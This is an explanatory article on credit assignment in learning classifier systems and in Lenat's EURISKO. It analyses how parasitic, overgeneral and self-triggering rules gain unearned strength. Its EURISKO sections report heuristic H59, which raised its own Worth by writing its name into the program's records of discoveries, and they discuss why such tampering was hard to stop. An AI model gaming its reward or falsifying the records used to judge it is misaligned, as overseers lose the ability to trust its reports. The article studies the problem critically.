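# Self-perpetuating rules in learning classifier systems and heuristic learners

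## How do classifier systems and heuristic learners decide which rules to keep?

A learning classifier system is a program that keeps a population of if-then rules, scores each rule on its past results, and breeds new rules from those that score well. John Holland of the University of Michigan, who also invented the genetic algorithm, introduced the idea in 1976 and published the first working version with Judith Reitman in 1978. In the same period, Douglas Lenat at Stanford began work on EURISKO, a program that searched for new concepts in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and a fleet-building war game, and for better rules of thumb to guide its own searches. The two designs are very different, but both store a number for each rule and use it to choose which rules to run, keep or copy.

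The designer intends the number to track how much a rule helps with the task, but it can fail to do so. Some rules are self-perpetuating, meaning that their own effects make the program more likely to keep, use or copy them, whether or not the system as a whole benefits. How this happens, and whether it merits comparison with a drive to survive, depends heavily on how the program assigns credit to its rules.

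### Rules, messages and bids

Holland called a single rule a classifier. In its simplest form, a classifier has one condition and one action, each a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #. The rules work on messages, which are fixed-length strings of 0s and 1s held in a small shared memory called the message list. Some messages come from the environment, through detectors that turn sensor readings into bits, and the rest come from rules. A condition matches a message if the two agree at every position, except that a # in the condition accepts either digit. Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, gives the example of the condition 1#1, which matches both 111 and 101. In an action, a # copies the digit at the same position in the matching message, so the rule IF 1#1 THEN 0#0 responds to 101 by posting 000.

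Holland and Burks describe the working cycle of a classifier system in *Method of controlling a classifier system*, a patent from the late 1980s. The program puts new input messages on a list, compares every message with every rule's condition, and notes which rules match. Room for new messages is limited, so the matching rules compete for it. The winners post their messages, and the program erases the old list. Some messages go to output devices and change something in the outside world. Others only trigger further rules, forming chains. If one rule puts a particular pattern of bits (a tag) into its message, and a second rule's condition requires that tag, the first rule works much like an instruction that calls the second.

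An auction settles the competition. Every rule carries a number called its strength, and Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, defines the bid of a rule C at time t as:

bid(C, t) = c × specificity(C) × strength(C, t)

Here c is a constant well below 1, for instance 1/8 or 1/4. Specificity measures how restrictive the condition is. Holland counts the positions that hold a 0 or a 1, whereas Bull takes the proportion of such positions. The proportion is safer because with a count and c at 1/8, a rule with nine fixed positions in its condition would bid more strength than it has. In Holland's 1985 version, the highest bidders always win. Holland and Burks draw the winners at random, favouring high bids, so that weaker rules sometimes win.

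The formula includes specificity because a rule that needs more information before it fires is, other things being equal, more likely to suit the situation. Specificity also lets general and specific rules coexist. When a general rule is right most of the time and a more specific rule covers some of its errors, the specific rule usually outbids it in those cases. A losing rule doesn't give up its bid, so the general rule avoids a loss. Holland calls this arrangement a default hierarchy and points out that the specific rule helps the general one survive. A rule that is often wrong can therefore be secure in the population, and in this case the system benefits from keeping it.

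### How credit travels back along a chain

Rewards often arrive well after the action that made them possible. A checkers program wins on the last move, but the decisive move may have come twenty moves earlier. Holland's bucket brigade passes credit back to the early rules without keeping a record of the whole sequence.

When a rule wins the auction, the program subtracts the bid from that rule's strength and adds the same amount to the rules whose messages it matched, split equally if there were several. On the next step, the winner gains strength in the same way if other winning rules match its message. Holland compares each rule to a middleman who buys from suppliers and sells to consumers, and who stays in business only if sales at least cover purchases. When the environment provides a reward, the program divides it equally among all the rules active on that step, in addition to any strength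 they gain from the winning rules of the next step.

In a simple example, three rules, A, B and C, always fire in that order. Each starts with a strength of 200 and bids one tenth of its strength. C receives a reward of 100 every time the chain runs. A responds to a message from the environment, not from another rule, so its bid leaves the chain.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 | 200 |
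| After pass 1 | 200 | 200 | 280 |
| After pass 2 | 200 | 208 | 352 |
| After pass 3 | 200.8 | 222.4 | 416.8 |

On the first pass every rule bids 20. A gets its 20 back from B, and B gets its 20 back from C, so neither gains. C pays 20 and earns 100. On the second pass C is stronger and bids 28, so B gains 8. On the third pass B bids 20.8, and A gains 0.8. Credit has moved back one rule per pass, which agrees with Holland's general estimate that credit takes on the order of n repetitions to reach a rule that acted n steps before the payoff.

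Those passes bring only the first trace of credit, though. A rule's strength stops changing when its bid equals its income. Because each bid is one tenth of the rule's strength, this happens when strength is ten times income. C therefore climbs towards 1,000, where it bids 100 and earns 100. B then collects 100 per pass and climbs towards 1,000 too, and A follows. By the same arithmetic, C passes 600 (halfway up) on the 7th pass, B on the 17th and A on the 27th. If the chain runs undisturbed for long enough, the first rule ends up as strong as the last.

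Holland thought the slowness was less serious than it looks, because some rules can bridge a long sequence. His example is a plan for going home. The details vary with where the car is and which errands need doing, but one general "going home" rule stays active from the start of the plan to the arrival, so it receives a share of the reward at the end. If the rule that starts the plan sends its message to this general rule, the first rule gains more strength the next time the plan runs, however many steps lie between the start and the reward. This remedy depends on the program having such a general rule, and on that rule's condition fitting the whole episode and little else.

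Once a rule's strength has settled, it is a multiple of the income the rule tends to collect. Holland hoped that rules would collect a steady income only when they belong to sequences that lead to payoff, and this is true by construction in the A, B, C chain. But the program never tests what would have happened without the rule, so a rule can gain unearned credit in several ways.

### Copying the strong and replacing the weak

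The bucket brigade can only rate existing rules. New ones come from a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding. Occasionally, the program picks strong rules as parents. Crossover cuts two parents at the same randomly chosen position and swaps the ends, so that each of the two offspring has the beginning of one parent and the end of the other. Mutation changes single symbols with low probability. The offspring then replace weak rules. In Bull's account, the program chooses both the parents and the rules to remove at random, but rules with higher scores are more likely to become parents and less likely to be removed.

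A rule's strength thus raises both its current bid and the number of later rules that resemble it. Holland and Burks describe a further effect. If a tag links two strong rules, offspring that inherit the tag may join the same chain and receive payments through it, and the tag can spread until it marks a cluster of related rules. In this case, a fragment of a rule multiplies because of the connections it makes.

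A rule that never matches anything never bids, so without some correction it would keep its starting strength forever. Holland and Burks therefore tax the strength of rules. A head tax takes a little strength from every rule at regular intervals, a bid tax applies to rules that match and bid, and a producer tax applies to rules that win and post messages. A rule must then gain strength just to stay level, and one that bids constantly because its condition is too broad is taxed each time.

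Bull stresses that the genetic algorithm in a classifier system breeds a team of rules, whereas its ordinary use is to search for one best solution. David Goldberg's controller for a simulated gas pipeline, an early application that Bull describes, had 60 rules and room for five messages. It had to detect leaks and set the inflow using hourly readings of flow and pressure, and it became effective after about 1,000 simulated days. Later designers changed what a rule's score measures. XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995, breeds rules according to how accurately they predict payoff instead of how much payoff they receive.

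### EURISKO: heuristics that work on heuristics

EURISKO, which has no auction or bucket brigade, stores its knowledge in units, records with named fields called slots. The unit for the union of two sets, for example, has an IsA slot that lists the classes the operation belongs to and a Worth slot with the value 650. A unit can represent a mathematical operation, a weapon, a user of the program or a kind of slot. It can also represent a heuristic, meaning a rule of thumb about what to try, what to avoid or how to judge a result.

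Worth is a score from 0 to 1,000. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, Lenat distinguishes two uses of it. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, had a score of 100 for how useful such guns are on a ship. This score had fallen that low because simulated battles showed that armour could make ships immune to the guns. The unit also had a score of 400, called MyWorth, for how useful it had been to EURISKO as a piece of knowledge. MyWorth had started at 500 and dropped after the program spent time on analogies between the gun and other weapons and got little out of them. Heuristics are meant to be useful to the program, and Lenat calls their score simply Worth.

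The program runs three nested loops. The outermost picks a topic, such as games or number theory. Every topic has an agenda, a list of proposed tasks, each with reasons for doing it and a rating based on those reasons. The middle loop takes the top task, say finding examples of prime numbers that are palindromes, and rechecks its reasons, which may be out of date. If the new rating is lower than the next task's, the program returns the task to the list and takes the next one. The innermost loop gathers the heuristics that might be relevant to the task and runs them until they finish or until time and memory run out. Other things being equal, it favors specific heuristics over general ones, fast ones over slow ones, and those with high Worth over those with low Worth. Because Worth is only one of several criteria, it has less influence over what runs than strength does in Holland's system.

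Since heuristics are units like any others, a heuristic can examine and rewrite other heuristics, and Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. In one case he describes, a heuristic called H12 had been used often. Another heuristic, which recommends generalizing any operator with a long record of success, put the task of generalizing H12 on an agenda. When the program reached that task, a third heuristic found that H12's first, quick test of relevance joined its parts with AND, and it made a copy that used OR instead. The copy passed the quick test much more often than H12 had, but it was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. The program gave each new heuristic only some chance of being applied, kept detailed records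 of how they did, and eventually retained the rule against replacing AND with OR and a variant of another.

Getting this to work took years. In the first attempts, from 1976, each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, either of which could hold more than a page of Lisp code. Changes to such large blocks almost always produced useless rules. Lenat and his program gradually split the two slots into many narrower ones, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce valid heuristics fairly often. Still, Lenat reports valuable new heuristics in the war game and in circuit design, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

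### The goal outside and the credit inside

Holland and Burks's patent separates a system's goal from the reward for reaching it and from the scores used to select rules. The fixed goal is what the designer set the whole system to achieve, and learning is not supposed to change it. A separate component, the payoff monitor, contains a description of the goal and checks the input messages for signs that the system has reached it. When it finds them, it triggers the external payoff, a reward from the task environment. Internal credit is the score that the system keeps for each of its rules, which Holland calls strength and Lenat calls Worth. Internal selection, the choice of which rules to keep and copy, uses this credit and has no access to the goal. The goal affects a rule only through the payoff, which reaches most rules only as credit passed on by other rules.

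EURISKO fits this description more loosely. Lenat's goal in the war game Traveller was to win a national tournament in fleet design, and EURISKO compared candidate fleets by simulating battles between them. Many of its discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. Such loopholes served Lenat's goal of winning. But one heuristic raised its own Worth by entering its name among the discoverers of valuable conjectures, which did not improve any fleet.

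Lenat intervened in EURISKO's internal selection. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He attributed the 1981 tournament win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program. The win is therefore weak evidence about what selection by Worth would have kept without his intervention.

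A classifier can only post messages. A separate mechanism adjusts its strength, so it can gain unearned credit only through the usual bids, payments and shared rewards. EURISKO's heuristics, by contrast, had full access to the program's code, including the code that scored them.

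## How can a rule gain strength without helping the system?

A short calculation shows how much strength a classifier can gain from the ordinary bids, payments and rewards. Suppose that each time a rule acts, it collects some average income, pays a fixed fraction of its strength as its bid, and loses a further fixed fraction to tax. Each action then changes its strength by:

change = income − (bid fraction + tax rate) × strength

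The strength stops moving when the change is zero, which gives:

resting strength = income / (bid fraction + tax rate)

A rule that collects 20 per action, bids a tenth of its strength and is not taxed therefore settles at a strength of 200. If it starts at 100, it bids 10, collects 20 and rises to 110, then to 119, and each further action closes a tenth of the remaining gap. A rule that starts at 300 falls to the same level. Income means everything the rule receives, including external payoff and the bids of other rules. The formula has no term for what the rule contributed, so two rules with the same income and the same deductions end up equally strong even if one made the whole contribution.

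The tax rate is the share of strength that a rule loses per action. Holland and Burks's bid and producer taxes fit this definition directly. Their periodic head tax takes a larger share of strength per action from a rule that rarely acts, because the tax is collected several times between actions.

A rule's resting strength is an average, and its actual strength seldom equals it exactly. In *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, Smith (2008) uses economics to derive the untaxed formula, treating each rule as a trader that estimates what its message will sell for, and he calls "steady state" a misnomer. In his example, a rule bids a tenth of its strength, and its message sells for 20 half the time. Its average income is 10, so its resting strength is 100. But when it bids from that level, its strength rises to 110 if the message sells and falls to 90 if it doesn't. A smaller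 bid fraction would shrink these swings, but the rule's strength would also respond more slowly to a real change in its income.

### Why a vague rule can be stronger than a precise one

The bid fraction is Holland's constant multiplied by the rule's specificity, which is the proportion of its positions that are fixed. Suppose the constant is 0.2 and two rules each collect 20 per action. The first has half of its positions fixed, so it bids a tenth of its strength and settles at 200. The second has a quarter fixed, so it bids a twentieth and settles at 400.

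Once their strengths settle, both rules bid 20, so neither has an advantage in the auction. But if the genetic algorithm picks parents in strict proportion to strength, it will copy the more general rule twice as often, although both earn the same. Smith gives this difference as the reason general rules can spread.

The same arithmetic weakens Holland's account of default hierarchies, in which a specific rule outbids a general one and so keeps it from making errors. The specific rule does bid more when both have the same strength, but without tax a rule's resting bid equals its average income, regardless of its specificity. Because bids also swing randomly around that level, the general rule will sometimes win in situations where the specific rule should have stopped it. Smith considers this a serious problem. He also thinks the arrangement is one-sided at best, since the general rule benefits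 from it and the specific rule gets nothing.

A tax of 5 per cent per action restores part of the difference. The general rule settles at a strength of 200 and bids 10, while the specific rule settles at about 133 and bids about 13. The specific rule now wins the auction more reliably, but the general rule still has more strength and therefore more offspring.

### Sharing a reward

Suppose two rules act on the same step, and 40 units arrive because of what one of them did, while the other did nothing useful. Under Holland's scheme the program splits the 40 equally, so each rule collects 20 and, with a one-tenth bid and no tax, settles at a strength of 200. The useful rule would have settled at 400 on its own. The useless rule is parasitic, meaning it receives credit for results that other rules produced.

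Besides contributing nothing, the parasite lowers the useful rule's bid from 40 to 20. A rival rule that earns 30 in the same situation now wins an auction it would have lost, so the system takes an action worth 30 when one worth 40 was available.

Copying makes this worse, up to a point. The two rules are equally strong, so the program is equally likely to copy either one. If it copies the parasite and the copy also acts, the reward divides three ways. Each rule then collects about 13 and settles at a strength of about 133, and the two parasites together take two thirds of the income. But each extra copy lowers the useful rule's bid. If the useful rule becomes too weak to win its auctions, the 40 units stop arriving and the parasites lose their income too.

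Holland considered one kind of parasite and argued that it would fail. In his example, rule C brings in payoff, but it can act only when the environment is in a suitable state and another rule has posted a certain message. Rule C0 puts the environment in that state and posts the message, while rule C1 only posts the message. After C1 acts, the environment is often in the wrong state for C to act, in which case C1 gets nothing back for the strength it bid. Holland expected C1's strength to fall until it could no longer compete.

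Holland set aside what he called the more interesting case, in which C0 and C1 act at the same time. The formula also covers this case. C0 prepares the environment, C follows, and C's bid is split equally between the two senders of the message. If C bids 40 and C1 always acts alongside C0, C1 receives 20 each time and its strength settles at 200, as in the example above. If only half of C1's actions coincide with C0's and it receives nothing for the rest, it averages 10 per action and its strength settles at 100. Holland's argument is sound for a parasite that acts alone, but a parasite that matches the same input messages as its host will usually act when the host does. Crossover and mutation readily produce such a rule, because the offspring of a strong rule often share most of its condition.

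### Needless middlemen

A rule can also gain strength by relaying a message between two others. Suppose A posts a message, M reposts it with slight changes, and B matches M's version and receives a payoff of 100. B could have matched A's message directly if its condition had differed in one or two positions. If each rule bids one-tenth of its strength and there is no tax, B's strength settles at 1,000 and B passes 100 to M. M therefore also settles at 1,000 and passes 100 to A, which settles at 1,000 as well.

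The computer scientist John Grefenstette proved the general result in 1988. At equilibrium every rule gives up exactly as much strength as it receives, so if all the rules in a chain bid the same fraction of their strength, they must all be equally strong. He added that real systems seldom reach equilibrium, because rewards vary and a rule may belong to several chains, but that strengths in a chain with fairly consistent rewards tend towards a common level. The proof does not depend on whether a rule is necessary. If M has half the specificity of its neighbours, it even settles at twice their strength, because it needs a strength of 2,000 to bid 100.

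In the untaxed chain, M doesn't lower A's final strength, which would settle at 1,000 without M too. But M adds a needless step to every pass and takes up a place on the message list. It also delays credit to the rule behind it, by about ten passes at the pace of the three-rule chain in the previous section.

A tax turns the delay into a lasting loss. If each rule bids a tenth of its strength and loses a hundredth to tax, B settles at 909 and passes about 91 to M. M settles at 826 and passes about 83 to A, which settles at 751. Without M, A would have settled at 826. The tax lowers A's strength the most because A is at the front of the chain, so M remains stronger than A even though A does necessary work.

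Rules that often fire in sequence have similar strengths, so Grefenstette had a program sort its rules by strength. This placed likely partners side by side, where crossover would tend to pass them on together. A needless middleman would be among those partners, because its strength indicates which rules it acts with but not whether they need it.

### Rules that pay themselves

A rule can match its own message. If a rule with the condition 1## and the action 1## reads the message 101, it copies the last two digits and posts 101 again. On the next step it matches that message, and if it wins the auction, the bucket brigade transfers its bid to the sender of the message, which is the same rule.

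The two payments cancel, so without tax the rule's strength stays the same however long the loop runs. With a tax of 1 per cent per step, its strength halves in 69 steps. A loop therefore creates no strength on its own. The same is true when two rules trigger each other in turn, because their bids only move strength between them. Their total strength stays constant, or shrinks if there is a tax.

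The position changes once credit from outside enters the loop, because the rule no longer has a net bid to pay. The bid fraction vanishes from the formula, and only the tax remains:

resting strength = outside income / tax rate

With an outside income of 1 unit per step and a tax of 1 per cent, the self-triggering rule's strength settles at 100. An ordinary rule with the same income and tax that bids a tenth of its strength would settle at about 9. Without a tax, the self-triggering rule's strength keeps growing for as long as the outside income continues. These figures assume that only the self-triggering rule sends the messages it reads. If another rule also posts a matching message, half of each bid goes to that rule, so the self-triggering rule no longer gets its full bid back.

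Under Holland's original scheme, a self-triggering rule easily gains outside income because it is active on every step and so takes a share of every external payoff. If a payoff of 100 arrives every tenth step and four active rules share it equally, a self-triggering rule among them collects 25 every ten steps, or 2.5 per step on average. With a 1 per cent tax, its strength settles at around 250. A rule that helps to earn the payoff, acts once in ten steps and pays the same tax when it acts settles at 227, slightly below the self-triggering rule, which contributed nothing.

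Holland's "going home" rule benefits from the same arrangement, but it is useful as a bridge because its condition corresponds to a real feature of the episode. The bucket brigade gives the same share to a rule that stays active by matching its own message, even though that rule tracks nothing in the environment.

A self-triggering rule is self-perpetuating even when its strength stays constant. Its action creates the condition for its next action, and it stays on the message list as long as its bid is high enough to win the auction. It becomes parasitic when it also receives part of the credit that other rules have earned.

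### Overgeneral rules

In the next example, each rule's credit comes only from its own actions. One rule applies in two equally common states, and its action earns 1,000 in the first and 0 in the second. A competing rule applies only in the second state and earns 300 there. The first rule is overgeneral, meaning that it earns its credit in some of the situations where it applies and acts wrongly in others. The example simplifies a longer chain in which Grefenstette used the same three payoffs.

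Every rule has a single strength, so what the overgeneral rule earns in the first state also raises its bid in the second. If it wins in both, its average income is 500. If each rule bids one-tenth of its strength and there is no tax, the overgeneral rule's strength settles at 5,000 and it bids 500, while the correct rule's strength settles at 3,000 and it bids 300. The overgeneral rule therefore wins in the second state even though it earns nothing there. The system averages 500 per step, although using the right rule in each state would give it 650.

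Failures lower the overgeneral rule's strength slowly, because each one removes only a tenth of it. It takes five failures in a row to reduce the strength from 5,000 to 2,952 and bring the rule's bid below 300. The next success in the first state adds 1,000 and restores the rule's lead.

Choosing the winner at random, with odds proportional to the bids, helps less than one might expect. The correct rule now wins some of the contests in the second state, but each win saves the overgeneral rule from a failure, which raises that rule's average income and therefore its next bid. The two effects balance when the overgeneral rule averages 600 per action. It then bids 600 against the correct rule's 300 and wins two thirds of the contests in the second state, and the system averages 550. Holland counted this protection as a benefit, but here it helps the overgeneral rule displace the correct one.

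An overgeneral rule harms the system only when a better rule exists and cannot outbid it. If no other rule could earn any reward in the second state, the overgeneral rule's mistakes there would not reduce the system's reward.

If the program deletes a purely parasitic rule, external payoff stays the same or rises, because the rules that produced the payoff are still there. If it deletes the overgeneral rule, the system gains 300 in the second state but loses 1,000 in the first until it finds a replacement. It is better to narrow an overgeneral rule's condition so that it keeps the successes and excludes the failures. Narrowing the condition of a parasitic rule wouldn't make it useful, because it has no successes of its own to keep.

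### Which of these need a message list?

Some classifier systems have no internal message list. Bull describes one called ZCS, a simplified design that Stewart Wilson published in 1994, in which the rules read only the environment. The program picks one matching rule, carries out its action, and divides any reward equally among all the matching rules that proposed the same action. Those rules also pass a share of their strength back to the rules that proposed the previous action. Most of the ways a rule can gain unearned strength remain in ZCS in some form.

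| Source of strength | Form that needs a message list | Form that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | A rule posts a redundant message and takes part of the reader's bid | Several rules act on one step and divide its reward |
| Needless middleman | A rule relays another rule's message | A rule makes a detour through the environment |
| Self-payment | A rule matches its own message | A rule leaves the environment in a state that it matches again |
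| Overgenerality | None | A rule matches two states and acts correctly in one |

The relay and the self-matching message need an internal list by definition. Their counterparts in the right-hand column need only a program that passes strength back to whichever rule acted on the previous step. For instance, a rule that steers a simulated animal into a wall leaves the animal where it was, so the rule matches again and receives the strength it gave up. ZCS discourages both detours and such loops by reducing the amount passed back by a fixed proportion. The wall-bumping rule loses a little strength every time, and a detour reduces the strength passed to every rule before it.

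### Westerdale's analysis of reward schemes

Each of these examples concerns a single rule. In *The Bucket Brigade is not Genetic*, T. H. Westerdale asked more broadly whether a credit scheme as a whole pushes a system towards higher payoff (in Grefenstette's *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, 1985). The systems he studied have a fixed set of rules and no separate message list. Each rule has a number called its availability, which a reward scheme changes over time. The program picks among the matching rules at random, with probability proportional to availability. Westerdale calls a scheme safe if, from any starting values, the average change it makes never lowers the average payoff per step.

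He first describes a scheme that imitates breeding. The program draws long random strings of rules, runs each string in the environment, and gives it offspring in proportion to the total payoff it collected. It then breaks all the strings into single rules and counts them to get the new availabilities. The scheme is safe because a theorem by the geneticist R. A. Fisher, relating natural selection to average fitness, applies to it.

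Westerdale then gives a version that needs no population of strings. Each payoff goes to all the rules that fired recently, with slightly less for those that fired longer ago. After each reward, the program scales down the strength of every rule that could have fired at the same moment, so the reward shifts the odds among those rules without raising their combined strength. As the discount for older rules approaches zero, this scheme has the same average effect as breeding the strings, so it is also safe.

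In Westerdale's version of the bucket brigade, a firing rule passes part of its accumulated credit to the rule that fired just before it, and a rule's availability grows with the credit it holds. The bucket brigade rewards a rule if the next rule usually succeeds, whatever happens this time, whereas the breeding scheme rewards it only if the steps that follow lead to payoff on that occasion. Westerdale calls the bucket brigade's method subgoal reward, because a rule gains credit for bringing about the conditions in which the next rule applies.

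A small example shows that subgoal reward is not safe. The environment allows only three sequences of rules: H-B-C, D-B-E and D-F-G. Rule E earns 10 and every other rule earns 0. H-B-C and D-B-E occur equally often, so B receives 10 from E half the time and nothing from C the other half, an average of 5. B passes this average back to whichever rule came before it. H is always followed by B, so it collects 5 even though its sequence never reaches E. D collects less than 5 because it is sometimes followed by F, which has nothing to pass back.

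Suppose that the two sequences through B each occur 40 per cent of the time and D-F-G occurs 20 per cent. D then collects about 3.3 per firing, although firing it leads to an actual payoff of about 6.7 on average. Firing H never leads to a payoff. The bucket brigade shifts the odds from D to H, even though D is the only rule that can start a paying sequence. It also shifts them from F to B, which helps. The availabilities determine which shift is faster. A safe scheme must not lower the average payoff from any starting point.

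The error persists even after F has disappeared. B now follows both H and D every time and pays them equally, so the payments don't favour D over H. If the program still chooses H half the time, it averages 5 per sequence when it could average 10.

In this example B is overgeneral and H is parasitic. B applies after both H and D but leads to payoff only after D. Because B has a single store of credit, the credit it earns when it follows D also reaches H. A parasite can thus gain strength from an overgeneral rule even though only one rule acts at a time and no rule sends a message. Westerdale notes that the scheme similarly misplaces blame, mildly penalizing the later rule for applying too widely while rewarding the earlier rule that led to the useless state.

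Westerdale proved less than his title might suggest. He left out Holland's auction because it was much harder to analyze, and he conceded that he could not rule out a reinterpretation that would reconcile the two kinds of scheme. Grefenstette partly addressed the omission by running a similar example with bids. A rule whose path ended in a payoff of 0 finished with a strength of 644, while a competitor whose path ended in a payoff of 300 finished with 300. The first rule ended up stronger because the next rule on its path earned 1,000 elsewhere. (His program scales payoffs by the bid fraction, so a strength of 300 corresponds to an income of 300.) He suspected that the fault lies in the bucket brigade itself, because its strengths predict the next internal payment and not necessarily any external reward.

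Westerdale still saw some value in subgoal reward. A single run may fail by bad luck, and rewarding a rule according to how its successor usually performs reduces the effect of that luck. He looked for a biological counterpart, a gene that gains by doing its own job well even when the organism has no use for the result, but could not make the idea work. He wrote that ecological models lead into "the quagmire of altruism", where he found the existing theory unhelpful. A more promising comparison was with parasites and symbionts that limit their own reproduction to avoid destroying their host, which in his terms amounts to paying the host. Since that restraint depends on selection between groups, he proposed letting groups of rules with different payment schemes compete. He returned to these questions in *Altruism in the Bucket Brigade* (1987) and *A Defense of the Bucket Brigade* (1989).

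## What did EURISKO's self-crediting rule do, and what does it show?

EURISKO's heuristics could gain unearned credit more directly than Holland's classifiers, because they could edit the records the program used to assign credit. H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth. Lenat reports that H59's own Worth quickly rose to about 999, nearly the highest possible score. He and his colleagues were excited, but when they examined the rule they couldn't see why it scored so well. They found out by monitoring it closely as the program ran.

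EURISKO recorded where its contents came from. Each unit had a slot called MyCreator, which named the person who had typed it in or the heuristic that had produced it. After a heuristic ran, the program also recorded the time and memory it had used and any new units it had made. Lenat's collaborator Russell Greiner wrote in *Overview of EURISKO* (1981) that AM, the program from which EURISKO grew, stored the reasons for its actions on the results they produced, so that it could judge a process by how often its results succeeded. This method works only if the records are true, and H59 made some of them false.

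Lenat doesn't give the formula that turned an entry in the list of discoverers into Worth, but a made-up example shows why the entries could add up so fast. Suppose ten different heuristics each find one good conjecture, and each conjecture brings its discoverers 10 points. If the program splits the points, each real discoverer gets 5 and H59 gets 5 ten times, for a total of 50. If the program gives every discoverer full credit, each real one gets 10 and H59 gets 100. Either way, H59 ends up with ten times as much as any heuristic that found a conjecture. When the points are split, H59 takes half of what the others earned, like the parasitic classifiers that share a reward. With full credit, the others lose no points, but they fall far behind H59 in the ranking.

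### What a Worth of 999 bought

High Worth moved a heuristic up the order in which the program ran its rules on a task, but this advantage was limited. The program first collected the heuristics attached to the concept it was working on, or to generalizations of that concept, without considering Worth, so a score of 999 could not get H59 into a task for which it was irrelevant. Worth was only one of several criteria for ordering the collected rules. Another was age, which favored older rules over any the program had made recently. When only a few rules applied, there was little reason to order them. Worth mattered most when many rules applied and the task ran out of time or memory before all of them had run.

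A record of successful use could bring a heuristic a second benefit, because such a record led EURISKO to try generalizing H12. H59 acted on every highly rated conjecture, so its record may well have looked excellent. But the task of generalizing H59 would have had to compete with others on the agenda, and the result would have been an altered version rather than a copy. EURISKO might then have discarded that version, as it did the altered H12.

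H59 was self-perpetuating because the Worth it gained raised its chance of running, though Lenat does not say how often its score made it run ahead of another rule. He does not report that EURISKO copied or generalized H59, or that it had any descendants, so there is no evidence that it also gained offspring, as a strong classifier does. H59 was among the first heuristics the program made, so it must have arisen from one lucky variation, or very few, without a long history of selection.

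### Why it was hard to stop

Lenat describes this general kind of manipulation as "particularly difficult to prevent". If he had added a heuristic that forbade rules to credit themselves, other heuristics could have rewritten or deleted it, because it would have been a unit like any other. A check in the credit-assignment code would have been no safer, because the heuristics could change that code too.

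EURISKO already kept some records that look relevant. When it stored a value in a slot, it could attach a justification, such as how precise the underlying values were. The justification described the quality of the value, and Lenat mentions no test of whether a rule was entitled to change the value. At some point EURISKO also began to count how often the conjecture-making part of each heuristic ran and how often it failed. Comparing those counts with the lists of discoverers might have exposed a rule that credited itself with conjectures it had never made. But the counts were also stored in slots, so a rule that could edit the lists could edit the counts too.

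EURISKO was open by design. Greiner writes that essentially everything in it was explicit and easy to modify, and that the same functions could edit both the program's own parts and facts about a subject. In 1981 its users still made almost all the significant changes, but he expected the program to start improving itself this way soon. Two years later, Lenat reported that attempts to let the program modify its own control code had always led to bugs.

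EURISKO did better with small pieces of Lisp, the language Lenat wrote it in. In one case it sped up a slow equality test by trying a faster test first. But it also discovered the concept of an atom, one of Lisp's basic symbols, and could then overwrite the data attached to atoms and wreck the environment it ran in. Lenat found this hard to prevent, too.

Lenat's eventual remedy for H59 was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He doesn't list what it contained or report any test of it. By his description, H59 didn't change the formula for Worth but changed the list of discoverers that the formula used, so locking only the formula would not have lowered its score. To work, the protected code had to control the list as well. It could, for example, enter the name of whichever heuristic was running when a conjecture appeared, and refuse later additions.

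If several heuristics run on a task and only one of them contributes to the result, even an accurate list of participants credits the others too, just as a shared reward does among classifiers.

### The rule that condemned itself

After H59, Lenat describes a second bug, which he considers even stranger. During what he calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, EURISKO produced the rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This rule was itself machine-made, and EURISKO picked it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem.

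Lenat says this was lucky, and a rough calculation supports him. If one of eleven machine-made heuristics calls for deleting all eleven, and the program deletes them one at a time in random order, the deletions stop when that heuristic is deleted. By then the program will have deleted five of the other ten on average, and there is a one in eleven chance that it will have deleted all ten.

Neither rule had to have a purpose to affect its own future. A rule that lowers its own standing tends to disappear early, while one that raises its standing stays around long enough for someone to notice it. This is a reason to expect more rules like H59 than like its opposite in a program that has run for a long time. But two anecdotes can't confirm this, and people intervened against H59 before anyone could see how long it would have lasted.

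### How good is the evidence?

Lenat describes H59 in one paragraph. He doesn't print the rule's code or a log of the run, and he doesn't say which heuristic produced the rule or when. He gives no count of self-crediting rules and no comparison of runs with and without the protected code. The rule's number is weak evidence of its date. Lenat added H61, H62 and H63 for the war game, and he was entering units for that game in June 1981. If the heuristics were numbered in order, H59 came earlier and had nothing to do with the game's fleets.

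The number of new heuristics was also small. In elementary mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and considered a thousand new concepts. It found 200 interesting, a judgment that people later confirmed, and 11 of those were valuable new heuristics. Lenat doesn't say how many heuristics the program made and threw away, so nobody can tell whether the fraction like H59 was one in twenty or one in several thousand.

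He also steered the program himself. He culled and rewarded heuristics during the war-game runs, could choose a topic by pointing at it with a cursor, and tidied up some of the mathematical concepts by hand. Some scores in EURISKO therefore reflected his opinion. H59's score probably didn't, since by his account it was already near the maximum before anyone understood the rule. But because he checked on the program daily and removed bad rules, its runs are weak evidence of what would happen in a program left alone for a month.

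Despite these gaps, the basic claim is easy to believe. Heuristics could write to the list of discoverers, and Worth depended on that list. It is a small step from there to a rule that adds its own name, and one observation is enough to show that this can happen. Lenat had no obvious reason to invent the bug, although it is a flattering one for the creator of a discovery program to report. The only evidence for H59 is the word of Lenat and his unnamed colleagues, whereas the tournament wins had outside witnesses and a games magazine published the winning fleet.

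### What a journalist added

George Johnson, a freelance writer who interviewed Lenat, retold the story a year later in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). In his version, the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. In Lenat's 1983 paper, the rule, H59, applies to conjectures rather than to concepts in general. It acts whenever a good conjecture appears and adds its name to the list of discoverers. A rule that replaced the name in a MyCreator slot would have done more harm, because the real creator would have lost all credit. Johnson may well have heard the details in his version from Lenat, but the 1983 paper doesn't confirm them.

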